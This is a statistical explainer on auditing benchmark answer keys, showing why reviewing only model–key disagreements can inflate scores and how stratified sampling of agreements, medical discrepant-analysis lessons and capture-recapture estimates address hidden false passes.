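raw score = (N − D) / N

reviewed score = (N − D + F) / N

true accuracy = (N − D + F − P) / N

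The reviewed score is therefore too high by exactly P / N, the share of all items that are false passes. Here that is 34 / 2,000, or 1.7 points.

The raw score is off by (F − P) / N, because false failures and false passes partly cancel. A review removes the false failures and leaves the false passes, so it can make the score less accurate. It brings the score closer to the truth only if P is smaller than F − P, which means:

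P < F / 2

False passes must be fewer than half the false failures. The table keeps the 90 false failures and varies the number of false passes.

| False passes | True accuracy | Error of the raw score (85.0%) | Error of the reviewed score (89.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.5% | −4.5 points | 0 |
| 34 | 87.8% | −2.8 points | +1.7 points |
| 45 | 87.25% | −2.25 points | +2.25 points |
| 90 | 85.0% | 0 | +4.5 points |
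| 180 | 80.5% | +4.5 points | +9.0 points |

The break-even point of 45 false passes is only 2.6% of the 1,700 agreements. A strong model agrees with the key so often that even a low error rate among the agreements can outweigh everything the experts find. Reviewing the disagreements doesn't show which row applies.

Comparing two models' reviewed scores removes the problem only if both have the same number of false passes. If a second model also had a reviewed score of 89.5% but had 134 false passes, its true accuracy would be 82.8%, five points below the first model's.

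### The limits on true accuracy

If nobody has reviewed any agreements, the number of false passes could be anything from zero to N − D. That gives these limits:

F / N ≤ true accuracy ≤ (N − D + F) / N

For the invented benchmark, the range is 4.5% to 89.5%. The upper limit is the reviewed score, which an auditor who trusts the experts can report as a maximum. The lower limit assumes that all 1,700 agreements are false passes, which is implausible but not ruled out by the data.

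An auditor can use outside knowledge to raise the lower limit on true accuracy. If at most 5% of the agreements are false passes, true accuracy is at least 85.3%, and if at most 10% are, it is at least 81%. A limit on the number of wrong keys also helps when every item has one right answer and the marker always recognises it, because a false pass then requires a wrong key. Suppose an earlier study showed that at most 200 of the 2,000 keys are wrong. Since 120 of those are among the disagreements, at most 80 are among the agreements, and true accuracy is at least 85.5%.

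### Chance and common misconceptions

On a yes/no item with a wrong key, a model that gets the answer wrong always matches the key. With four options, a model that picks one of the three wrong ones at random matches a wrong key a third of the time. With a free-form answer such as a number, a wrong answer rarely matches a wrong key by chance.

Write a for the chance that the model is right on an item with a wrong key, and s for the chance that it gives the key's answer when it is wrong. If there are K wrong keys, the expected numbers are:

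false failures = K × a

false passes = K × (1 − a) × s

Putting these into the rule P < F / 2 gives the lowest value of a at which a review helps:

a > 2s / (2s + 1)

| Type of item | Chance that a wrong answer matches the wrong key (s) | The review helps if the model is right on more than |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 100% | 67% of items with wrong keys |
| Four options, strongly shared mistakes | 70% | 58% |
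| Four options, random mistakes | 33% | 40% |
| Ten options, random mistakes | 11% | 18% |

Chance agreement on wrong answers is therefore a small problem for a strong model, but mistakes with a common cause are more serious. Suppose an item asks for the hottest planet in the solar system, and the key is Mercury because its author assumed that the planet closest to the Sun is the hottest. The right answer is Venus, whose thick atmosphere traps heat. A model that makes the same assumption gets credit for a wrong answer.

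The 70% in the table is in line with how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer in Degtiarev and colleagues' MMStar data, although those figures compare models with each other rather than with a mistaken author.

Guo measured how often models match wrong labels. The typical ImageNet program was marked wrong on 53% of the wrongly labelled images, so it gave the same wrong label on the other 47%. On CIFAR-10, the typical program repeated 53% of the wrong labels. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories would match a wrong label about once in a thousand images. Many of these programs learned from labels collected the same way as the test labels, so they may have learned the labellers' habits as well as being misled by the same pictures. A language model that has never seen a benchmark's labels would probably repeat fewer of the wrong ones.

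### Keys written by a similar model

If a language model wrote a benchmark's answer key, a related model is likely to make some of the same mistakes. In the extreme case, a model takes a test whose key it wrote, gives the same answers again and scores 100%, which leaves no disagreements to review.

Suppose a model writes the answer keys for 2,000 items and gets 100 of them wrong. A newer version of the model repeats 80 of those mistakes and answers the other 20 items correctly. A review of the newer model's answers that were marked wrong would find only 20 of the wrong keys, and it would find fewer if the two models shared more mistakes. Correcting those 20 keys would move the newer model's score from three percentage points too high to four.

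Involving people doesn't always prevent this. In ReaL, one of the two relabellings of ImageNet, people accepted or rejected categories that models had proposed. Guo points out that this process can miss a wrong label when no model proposed the right category.

### Training on the key

Models can also learn a benchmark's answers in training. OpenAI suspected this of GPT-5.2 after it solved the 31 almost impossible tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One of these tasks involves Django, a framework for building websites. Its hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

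To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark, with up to 15 turns to vary its approach. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the original programmers' fix or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. This is good evidence that all three were trained on some of the benchmark, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks were affected.

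The 31 solutions aren't necessarily false passes, since the code may do everything the description asks. But an auditor who reviewed only GPT-5.2's failures would miss these 31 flawed tasks, which a model without that knowledge could still fail unfairly. If later audits of the same benchmark find fewer flawed items among the failures, that may be because models have memorised more of the answers.

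Memorising a wrong key does more damage, because it can replace a correct answer with a wrong one that is marked correct. Suppose the model in the invented benchmark trains on the answers and memorises the keys for 60 of the 120 disagreements where the key is wrong. Before that training, it had answered 45 of these 60 items correctly and 15 incorrectly.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 85.0% | 88.0% |
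| False failures | 90 | 45 |
| False passes | 34 | 94 |
| Reviewed score | 89.5% | 90.25% |
| True accuracy | 87.8% | 85.55% |

The model now gives 45 fewer correct answers, but its raw and reviewed scores are both higher. The experts would also find half as many false failures, which could look like an improvement in the benchmark.

### Tests that check too little

In programming benchmarks, incorrect code can pass without a wrong answer in the key, because the hidden tests may not check part of the task, as OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro. Even an unusual error can pass this way, since the model and the tests don't need to share a mistake.

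Two studies of SWE-bench Verified allow a rough comparison of false passes with false failures. If every solution that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests was right, about 8.9% of all responses in their study were correct but marked wrong. The systems they studied passed about 75% of the time. In a separate study, Yu and colleagues' stricter tests rejected 19.78% of the passing code changes. If the same share of the passes in Aggarwal and Hu's study were wrong, about 15% of all responses would be false passes.

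| | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Raw | 75% |
| After correcting only the false failures | 84% |
| After correcting both | 69% |

On these figures, reviewing only the failures would increase the error from 6 points to 15. The studies covered different systems, and the stricter tests may have rejected some valid changes. But the review would reduce the error only if fewer than about 6% of the passing changes were wrong, which would require roughly 70% of the stricter tests' rejections to be mistaken.

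### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical researchers argued over the same design in the 1990s. A laboratory evaluating a new test for a disease often has only an imperfect older test, called the reference, to compare it with, and this can make a good test look poor. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite a hypothetical test that detects 98% of infections but appears to detect only 67.1% when compared with a faulty reference.

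Discrepant analysis is an attempt to fix this. The laboratory gives everyone both tests and applies a third test, the resolver, only where the first two disagree. It then changes the reference result wherever the resolver contradicts it and recalculates the new test's accuracy. In a benchmark audit, the model takes the place of the new test, the key is the reference, and the expert is the resolver.

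The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical tests, advises against this. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, issued in 2007, includes an example with 220 people:

| New test | Reference | People | Have the condition | Don't have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
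| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |
| **Total** | | **220** | **51** | **169** |

The two tests disagree on nine people. A perfect resolver agrees with the new test on eight of them and with the reference on one. It is never applied to the seven people on whom both tests are wrong, six of whom have the condition.

| Measure | Compared with the reference | After discrepant analysis | True value |
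|---|---|---|---|
| Results that agree or are correct | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| Sensitivity | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Specificity | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |

Sensitivity is a medical test's accuracy among people who have the condition, and specificity is its accuracy among people who don't. Discrepant analysis here makes the overall figure and the sensitivity estimate less accurate, but it makes the specificity estimate more accurate. The overall figure gets worse under the same rule as for benchmarks, because the seven shared errors are more than half of the eight cases where the new test was right and the reference wrong.

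The new test's agreement can't fall, because results can move from disagreement to agreement but never the other way. The FDA points out that agreement would improve even if coin flips resolved the disagreements. If an auditor of the invented benchmark replaced the experts with coin flips, the auditor would accept the model's answer in about 150 of the 300 disagreements, and the score would rise from 85% to 92.5%.

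Resolving the conflicts can still show which test is right more often. In the example, the reference made eight errors among the nine conflicts and the new test made one, so the reference looks as if it makes eight times as many errors. Adding the seven errors they share brings the totals to 15 and 8, so the reference actually made less than twice as many. The difference is seven in both cases because a shared error counts against both tests. In the invented benchmark, the key is right on 180 disagreements and the model on 90, so the key is 4.5 points more accurate than the model, however many false passes there are.

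### The dispute over chlamydia tests

The argument began with DNA-based tests for chlamydia. Laboratories had relied on growing the bacterium in cell culture, which misses some infections. When a DNA test was positive and the culture negative, the DNA test was often right, and many researchers used discrepant analysis to credit it for those correct results.

In *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, Hadgu (1996) argued that discrepant analysis overestimates sensitivity and specificity, even when a perfect test resolves the conflicts, and concluded that researchers should not use it to evaluate diagnostic tests.

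*Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (1998) partly defended the method. It found that, under conditions typical of chlamydia testing, the bias in specificity was small and generally less than the bias from using culture alone. But the bias in sensitivity depended heavily on whether culture ever gave a false positive. The study considered a version of the method that retests only people with a positive DNA test and a negative culture. Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 are infected, and culture gives a false positive for just 1% of the other 900, which is nine people. When the DNA test correctly gives a negative result for these nine, they are counted as infections it missed because nobody retests them.

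Hawkins and colleagues explain why no general rule could settle the dispute. The reference can miss a real case or report a false one, and the new test can be positive or negative each time, so there are four kinds of reference error. The bias depends on the counts of all four. Discrepant analysis always gives higher figures than the original comparison, but either set of figures can be closer to the truth. The half rule for benchmarks is a simple case with two counts, F and P.

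Later advice has mostly been against the technique. In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) reviewed 209 articles on evaluating tests without a perfect reference and reported that discrepant analysis is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. The FDA says it knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the conflicts. It recommends publishing the original comparison and listing any retest results separately. An auditor could likewise report the raw score alongside the number of disagreements decided each way.

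The FDA also warns against judging a new test by a standard that depends on the test's own results. An answer key corrected only where one model disagreed with it is such a standard. If that model and the key share a wrong answer, the error stays in the key, and a second model that answers correctly is still marked wrong. The corrected key therefore tends to favour the model that the auditor used to find the errors.

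### Lenient and strict scoring on ImageNet-Hard

Guo's study of ImageNet-Hard shows how much the hidden errors can matter. For the half of the benchmark that comes from ImageNet, Guo compared the original labels with the categories people found in each image during the later relabelling. Lenient scoring accepts both the original label and those categories, so, like a disagreement review, it can only raise a score. Strict scoring accepts only the categories people found.

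| Scoring | Images | Best model's original score | Corrected score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | All with a settled relabelling | 62.5% | 70.5% | +8.0 points |
| Strict | The 4,767 that contain an ImageNet category | 64.3% | 65.3% | +1.0 point |

The image sets differ because 13% of the images contain none of ImageNet's categories and so have no correct answer under strict scoring. The original scores therefore differ too.

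Strict scoring changed about 440 of the model's answers from wrong to right, or 26% of its original errors, and about 400 from right to wrong, or 13% of its original successes. These changes nearly cancel, and the 95% interval for the change in score, −0.2 to 2.2 points, includes zero. Correcting only the answers wrongly marked as errors on these 4,767 images would have raised the score to about 73.6%, more than 8 points above the strict result, while the original score was only 1 point below it. A one-sided correction stops helping when there are half as many false passes as false failures, and here there were about 90% as many.

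The problem looks worse when the images that strict scoring leaves out are considered. Going by Guo's percentages, the model gave the original label on about half of them, even though the people who relabelled them found no ImageNet category in them. Counting all of those answers as wrong would reduce the model's score on the larger set from 62.5% to about 57%. Leaving the images out is reasonable, since no answer to them can be right, but an auditor who looked only at the model's failures would miss the half on which the model gave the original label.

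A review of this model's failures would also have missed about two-fifths of the images with wrong labels. Of every 100 images, 32 had no correct accepted answer. The model was marked wrong on 19 of these, which made up half (51%) of its errors, and it matched a wrong label on the other 13.

The models' ranking changed less than their scores might suggest. Under strict scoring, no model in the top ten moved more than two places. The rank correlation between the original and corrected orders was 0.93 (1 means identical orders). All 103 models were image classifiers, and many were trained on ImageNet's own labels, so a language model may share fewer errors with its answer key.

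## Reviewing a sample of the agreements

To find false passes, experts have to look at answers that the benchmark marked right. A random sample of the 1,700 such answers in the invented benchmark is enough to estimate how many are wrong.

An auditor can't turn the results of a disagreement review into a corrected score without also reviewing a sample of the agreements. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed all 46 records in one dataset where the two best models' labels differed from the annotators', and found that the annotators had made many of the mistakes. Crediting the models would have raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 91% and o3-mini's to 87.5%, but the study calls that conclusion premature because nobody had checked the records where the models and the annotators agreed.

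### The two-stratum estimator

The agreements and the disagreements form two strata. A is the number of agreements, p_A is the share of reviewed agreements that are false passes, and p_D is the share of reviewed disagreements that are false failures. As before, N is the number of items and D is the number of disagreements.

true accuracy = (A × (1 − p_A) + D × p_D) / N

Suppose experts review 100 agreements and find 2 false passes, and review 90 disagreements and find 27 false failures. The estimate is:

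(1,700 × 0.98 + 300 × 0.30) / 2,000 = 87.8%

To estimate the number of wrong keys, use the share of reviewed items with a wrong key in each stratum, k_A and k_D:

wrong keys = A × k_A + D × k_D = 1,700 × 0.02 + 300 × 0.40 = 154

The experts have to judge the key and the response separately, since both can be wrong.

The accuracy estimate has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 85% to 90.5%. Almost three-quarters of the variance comes from the agreements, even though the experts reviewed more agreements than disagreements.

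An auditor can split either group further. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses the same kind of estimator and sorts all the model's answers, right and wrong, into strata by the model's confidence in them.

### What a clean sample rules out

If experts review 100 agreements and find nothing wrong, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% on the error rate, or about 50 false passes among the 1,700 agreements. That many would change accuracy by 2.5 points. After 300 clean reviews, the limit falls to about 17 false passes, or 0.9 points. Both are one-sided 95% confidence limits. An exact calculation that accounts for the finite number of agreements gives limits of 48 and 15 false passes.

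A random sample of 100 agreements can easily contain no errors even when the full set has some. The invented benchmark has 34 false passes, and such a sample would include none of them about 12% of the time.

It takes less work to check whether correcting the false failures made the score more accurate. With 90 false failures, the correction helps if there are fewer than 45 false passes. Reviewing about 110 agreements and finding no false passes would establish that.

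A small sample from a large stratum can miss many errors. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, had a language model check the materials for 1,507 computer-security tasks in two separate rounds. The model gave the same label in both rounds for 1,400 tasks, and reviewers rechecked 90 of these without seeing its labels. They changed two labels, both in a stratum of 149 tasks, so the weighted estimate is 12 wrong labels among the 1,400.

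But the largest stratum, the 1,134 tasks that the model had passed in both rounds, received only 40 reviews. Those reviews turned up no errors, yet the stratum's error rate could still be as high as 7.5%, or about 85 tasks. Ding and Wu therefore don't treat their weighted rate as an upper limit.

### Why most of the reviews go to the agreements

Neyman allocation divides the reviews in proportion to each stratum's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its verdicts.

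| Stratum | Items | Share of wrong marks | Standard deviation | Size × standard deviation | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 1,700 | 2% | 0.14 | 238 | 63% |
| Disagreements | 300 | 30% | 0.46 | 137 | 37% |

Although only 2% of the agreements are wrong, they get 63% of the reviews. Their verdicts vary about a third as much as those on the disagreements, but there are nearly six times as many agreements. With 200 reviews, each reviewed agreement represents about 13 items and each reviewed disagreement about four, so finding one more false pass in the sample changes the estimate much more than finding one more false failure.

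The next table shows the standard error of the accuracy estimate for different ways of dividing 200 reviews, ignoring the finite-population correction.

| Agreements reviewed | Disagreements reviewed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 2.7 points |
| 100 | 100 | 1.4 points |
| 127 | 73 | 1.3 points |
| 170 | 30 | 1.6 points |

Splitting the reviews evenly between agreements and disagreements is almost as good as using the best split, which depends on error rates the auditor doesn't know in advance. If 0.5% of the agreements were wrong, the best split would give them 47% of the reviews, and if 10% were wrong, it would give them 79%.

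A pilot round of reviews can help with this choice. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a rule for checking AI labels that uses a pilot to decide whether the next reviews should go to records the AI flagged, records it didn't flag, or both. In one test on job advertisements, with a pilot of 350 reviews, the AI's missed cases caused an estimated 91% of the bias, with a wide 90% interval of 58% to 99%. Under the rule, the next reviews therefore went to the unflagged records.

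All this applies to estimating true accuracy. An auditor who only wants to count the false failures should spend every review on the disagreements.

### The SynthAVE audit

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, used this design on 12,726 product descriptions, each paired with a claim such as "the colour is silver". A program that generated the data labelled each claim correct, incorrect or impossible to determine. A panel of 21 AI judges (seven models with three prompts each) then labelled the same claims by majority vote. The generated labels serve as the answer key and the panel's labels as the model's answers.

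The panel agreed with the generated label on 11,310 items, or 88.9%. An expert reviewed all 1,416 disagreements and found that the generated label was wrong on 946 of them. The panel was right on 786 of those 946.

An expert also audited 400 of the agreements, 100 on which the judges were unanimous and 300 on which they were split:

| Agreements | Items | Audited | Overturned | Estimated errors |
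|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous panel | about 4,610 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Split panel | about 6,700 | 300 | 12 (4%) | 268 |

The expert overturned 3% of the audited labels. Items with a split panel were overrepresented, making up 75% of the sample but 59% of all the agreements. Weighting each group by its share of all the agreements gives an estimated error rate of 2.4%.

Even at this low rate, the agreements contain more than a fifth of all the wrong labels, 268 of about 1,214. Counting these errors lowers the estimated accuracy of both the generated labels and the panel. The panel's final figure below comes from applying the two-stratum estimator to the paper's counts.

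| What the experts have checked | Accuracy of the generated labels | Accuracy of the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Unknown | 88.9% agreement with the labels |
| The disagreements | 92.6% | 95.0% |
| The disagreements and a sample of the agreements | 90.5% | 92.9% |

Reviewing the disagreements made the panel's score more accurate, because the estimated 268 false passes are fewer than half of the 786 false failures. But after that review, the score was about two points too high.

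The published dataset uses the expert's labels for the disagreements, so the remaining errors are those among the agreements. Scarinci and colleagues estimate that 97.9% of the final labels are right, with a 95% interval of 96.7% to 99.0%. That interval includes the uncertainty in the 12 out of 300 but is calculated as if the error rate among the unanimous items were known to be zero. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 100 reviews is consistent with up to about 138 errors among the 4,610 unanimous items, or 1.1% of the dataset.

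Webber's method, which starts each stratum with half an imaginary error, includes the uncertainty in both groups and gives an interval of about 96.2% to 98.7%. Applied to the split-panel items alone, it gives 96.5% to 98.8%. A little over half of the drop in the lower limit therefore comes from the unanimous items, and the rest comes from the change of method.

The expert's judgment also adds uncertainty. The expert was unsure about 6 of the 400 items, and counting them all as errors would raise the estimated error rate of the final labels from 2.1% to 3.0%. A second annotator relabelled the 400 items without seeing the first set of answers. The paper reports that the two annotators agreed on 395 items, but also that the first overturned 12 labels and the second only 5. These figures conflict, because if the two differed on only 5 items, the second must have overturned at least 7 labels.

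### When the errors collect in one part of the agreements

The error rate can vary far more among the agreements than it did in SynthAVE. *Label-Free Role-Aware Segmentation of Classroom Recordings* (Jain, Fütterer and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of labels for whether a teacher or a student was speaking, one from a program and one from written transcripts. An annotator listened to about 5,000 short clips without seeing either label, including samples from the parts where the two labels agreed.

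The transcript was wrong for 3.5% of the audited time that it and the program both labeled "teacher", but for 56.5% of the audited time both labeled "student", mostly because nobody was speaking. The "student" parts made up 22% of the time on which the program and transcript agreed, but contained about 82% of the errors. One small sample drawn from all the agreements could have estimated the overall error rate, but would have provided little evidence that the "student" labels were so poor.

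Correcting the labels raised the program's score for detecting the teacher from 0.84 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. The score can therefore rise a lot even when the review includes a sample of the agreements, if the reference is wrong often enough where the two disagree. One person made all these judgments, so the exact figures are less certain than the sample size suggests.

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) gives an example from a test of writing database queries. Reviewers checked all 73 questions that an earlier automated audit had flagged as faulty. They also checked 40 random questions from each of two unflagged groups: the 130 with rejected answers, and the 305 on which the tests had rejected none of four models' answers. The weighted estimate is that 17.5% of the 508 questions, or about 89, are faulty. Since only 73 questions were flagged, at least 16 of the estimated 89 were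 not.

### TACRED and its control group

An early audit of this kind looked at TACRED, a set of about 106,000 sentences for testing whether a program can identify how two people, organisations or other things in a sentence are related. Crowd workers had labelled each sentence with one of 41 relations, such as a person's employer, or with "no relation".

In *TACRED Revisited*, Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020) ran 49 programs on the development and test sets. Trained annotators then relabelled every sentence that at least half of the programs got wrong, along with a control group of sentences that at least 39 programs got right.

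| Group | Labels changed, test set | Labels changed, development set |
|---|---|---|
| At least half of the programs wrong | 49.9% | 52.1% |
| Control: at least 39 programs right | 8.9% | 8.1% |

The control group shows that labels can be wrong even when most programs agree with them. But 8.9% isn't an estimate for all the easy sentences, because the team drew up to 20 controls for each label, however common it was. "No relation" accounts for about 79.5% of TACRED but only 20 of the 427 test controls. The annotators changed none of those 20, but with so small a sample, the error rate for that label could still be as high as about 15%. Sentences that 11 to 24 of the programs got wrong weren't in either group, so the audit provides no information about them.

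In *Re-TACRED*, Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021) later had crowd workers relabel the whole dataset. The new labels differ from the old ones on 23.9% of the sentences. Three-quarters of the changes were from "no relation" to one of the relations, and the earlier control group had hardly sampled sentences labeled "no relation".

However, the 23.9% also reflects changes that Stoica and colleagues made to the label definitions, so it is not purely an error rate. The label for the city of an organisation's headquarters now covers any city where the organisation has a branch. Another label now applies when a name and a pronoun refer to the same person, as in "Holly" and "her", a pattern found in nearly 10% of TACRED. The team also removed almost 14,800 sentences that were ambiguous or not in English.

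TACRED's creators had checked 300 random sentences and judged 6.7% of the labels wrong, with a 95% Wilson interval of 4.4% to 10.1%. Sampling chance can't explain the difference between 6.7% and 23.9%. The new definitions and stricter checking probably account for much of it, but the published figures don't separate their effects.

### Sampling without regard to any model

An auditor can also ignore the models' answers and draw items at random from the whole benchmark. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) did this for MMLU. Fourteen experts checked 100 random questions from each of its 57 subjects, 5,700 in all, to create a dataset called MMLU-Redux.

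Gema and colleagues found faults in more than 9% of the MMLU questions they checked, and in 57% of those on virology. The subjects differ greatly in size, so a small one such as virology has too much influence on the raw rate. After weighting by subject size, they estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are faulty.

Yue and Vance's review of unanimous disagreements with the answer key confirmed 63 wrong keys among 5,406 MMLU questions, or 1.2%. MMLU-Redux's rate measures something different, since it also counts unclear questions and those with several right answers. But its random sample includes questions where models agree with a wrong key, which a review of disagreements cannot find.

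The random sample also showed that models sometimes get credit for matching faulty keys. In professional law and formal logic, some models scored at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the answers.

A simple random sample needs more reviews than the two-stratum design for the same precision. To estimate true accuracy in the invented benchmark with a standard error of 1.3 points, it would need about 600 reviews instead of 200. To estimate the number of wrong keys, it would need about twice as many reviews as the two-stratum design. But the checked keys can be used for any model. For each new model, an auditor can sort the same sample into agreements and disagreements and judge only the answers the experts haven't seen.

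### Using a second model to find the hidden errors

An option that takes less work is to run a second model and review the items on which it disagrees with the key. Of these, only the items on which the first model agreed with the key need new reviews. This finds some of the hidden errors, and auditors may be tempted to use the overlap between the two reviews to estimate how many are left.

The method for doing this is called capture-recapture. Ecologists use it to count animals by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, describes a version by the mathematician George Pólya. If one proofreader finds a errors, another finds b, and they have c in common, the total is approximately:

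total errors = a × b / c

Suppose that reviewing the first model's disagreements finds 120 wrong keys, reviewing the second model's finds 110, and 100 are in both lists.

total wrong keys = 120 × 110 / 100 = 132

The two reviews found 130 different wrong keys, so the estimate implies that only two are left. The invented benchmark actually has 154, so 24 are left:

| | Second review finds it | Second review misses it | Total |
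|---|---|---|---|
| **First review finds it** | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| **First review misses it** | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| **Total** | 110 | 44 | 154 |

The formula assumes that the second review is equally likely to find a wrong key whether or not the first review found it. Here, the second review finds 83% of the wrong keys that the first found (100 of 120) but only 29% of those that the first missed (10 of 34). If the reviews were independent, they would share about 86 errors, and the formula would give about 154. The actual overlap of 100 makes the first review look more complete than it is.

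The confidence interval gives no warning of this. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) gives the variance for Chapman's version of the formula, which adds small corrections for limited counts:

variance = (a + 1)(b + 1)(a − c)(b − c) / ((c + 1)² × (c + 2))

Chapman's estimate for the two reviews is also 132, with a 95% interval of 129 to 135, and the true total is well outside that interval. The paper used the method on two automated searches and treated its result as a diagnostic because the searches tended to find the same cases.

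Models probably have the same problem because they make many of the same mistakes. The 21 judges in SynthAVE had an average error correlation of 0.36, so Scarinci and colleagues calculate that they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Both models may miss a wrong key based on a common misconception, even if they catch obvious errors.

Reviewers' mistakes can instead raise the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes this problem in wildlife surveys, where errors in reading DNA create "ghost" animals that are never caught again. If the second review wrongly reported ten correct keys that the first hadn't reported, the estimate would rise from 132 to 144, which is closer to 154 only by accident.

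Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture by using it to estimate a known number of AI agent actions from incomplete logs. With two logs that lost records in the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was about 54 actions too low on average. When the estimate also used the final state of the system, which didn't depend on the logs, the interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs.

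A random sample of items can provide that kind of independent second list for a benchmark. If experts check the keys of 500 random items, they should find about 38.5 wrong ones on average, of which 30 are also among the 120 from the first model's disagreements. The formula then gives:

120 × 38.5 / 30 = 154

The two lists are independent here because the auditor chose the 500 items at random. About 75 of them would be disagreements that the experts had already reviewed, leaving about 425 agreements to review.
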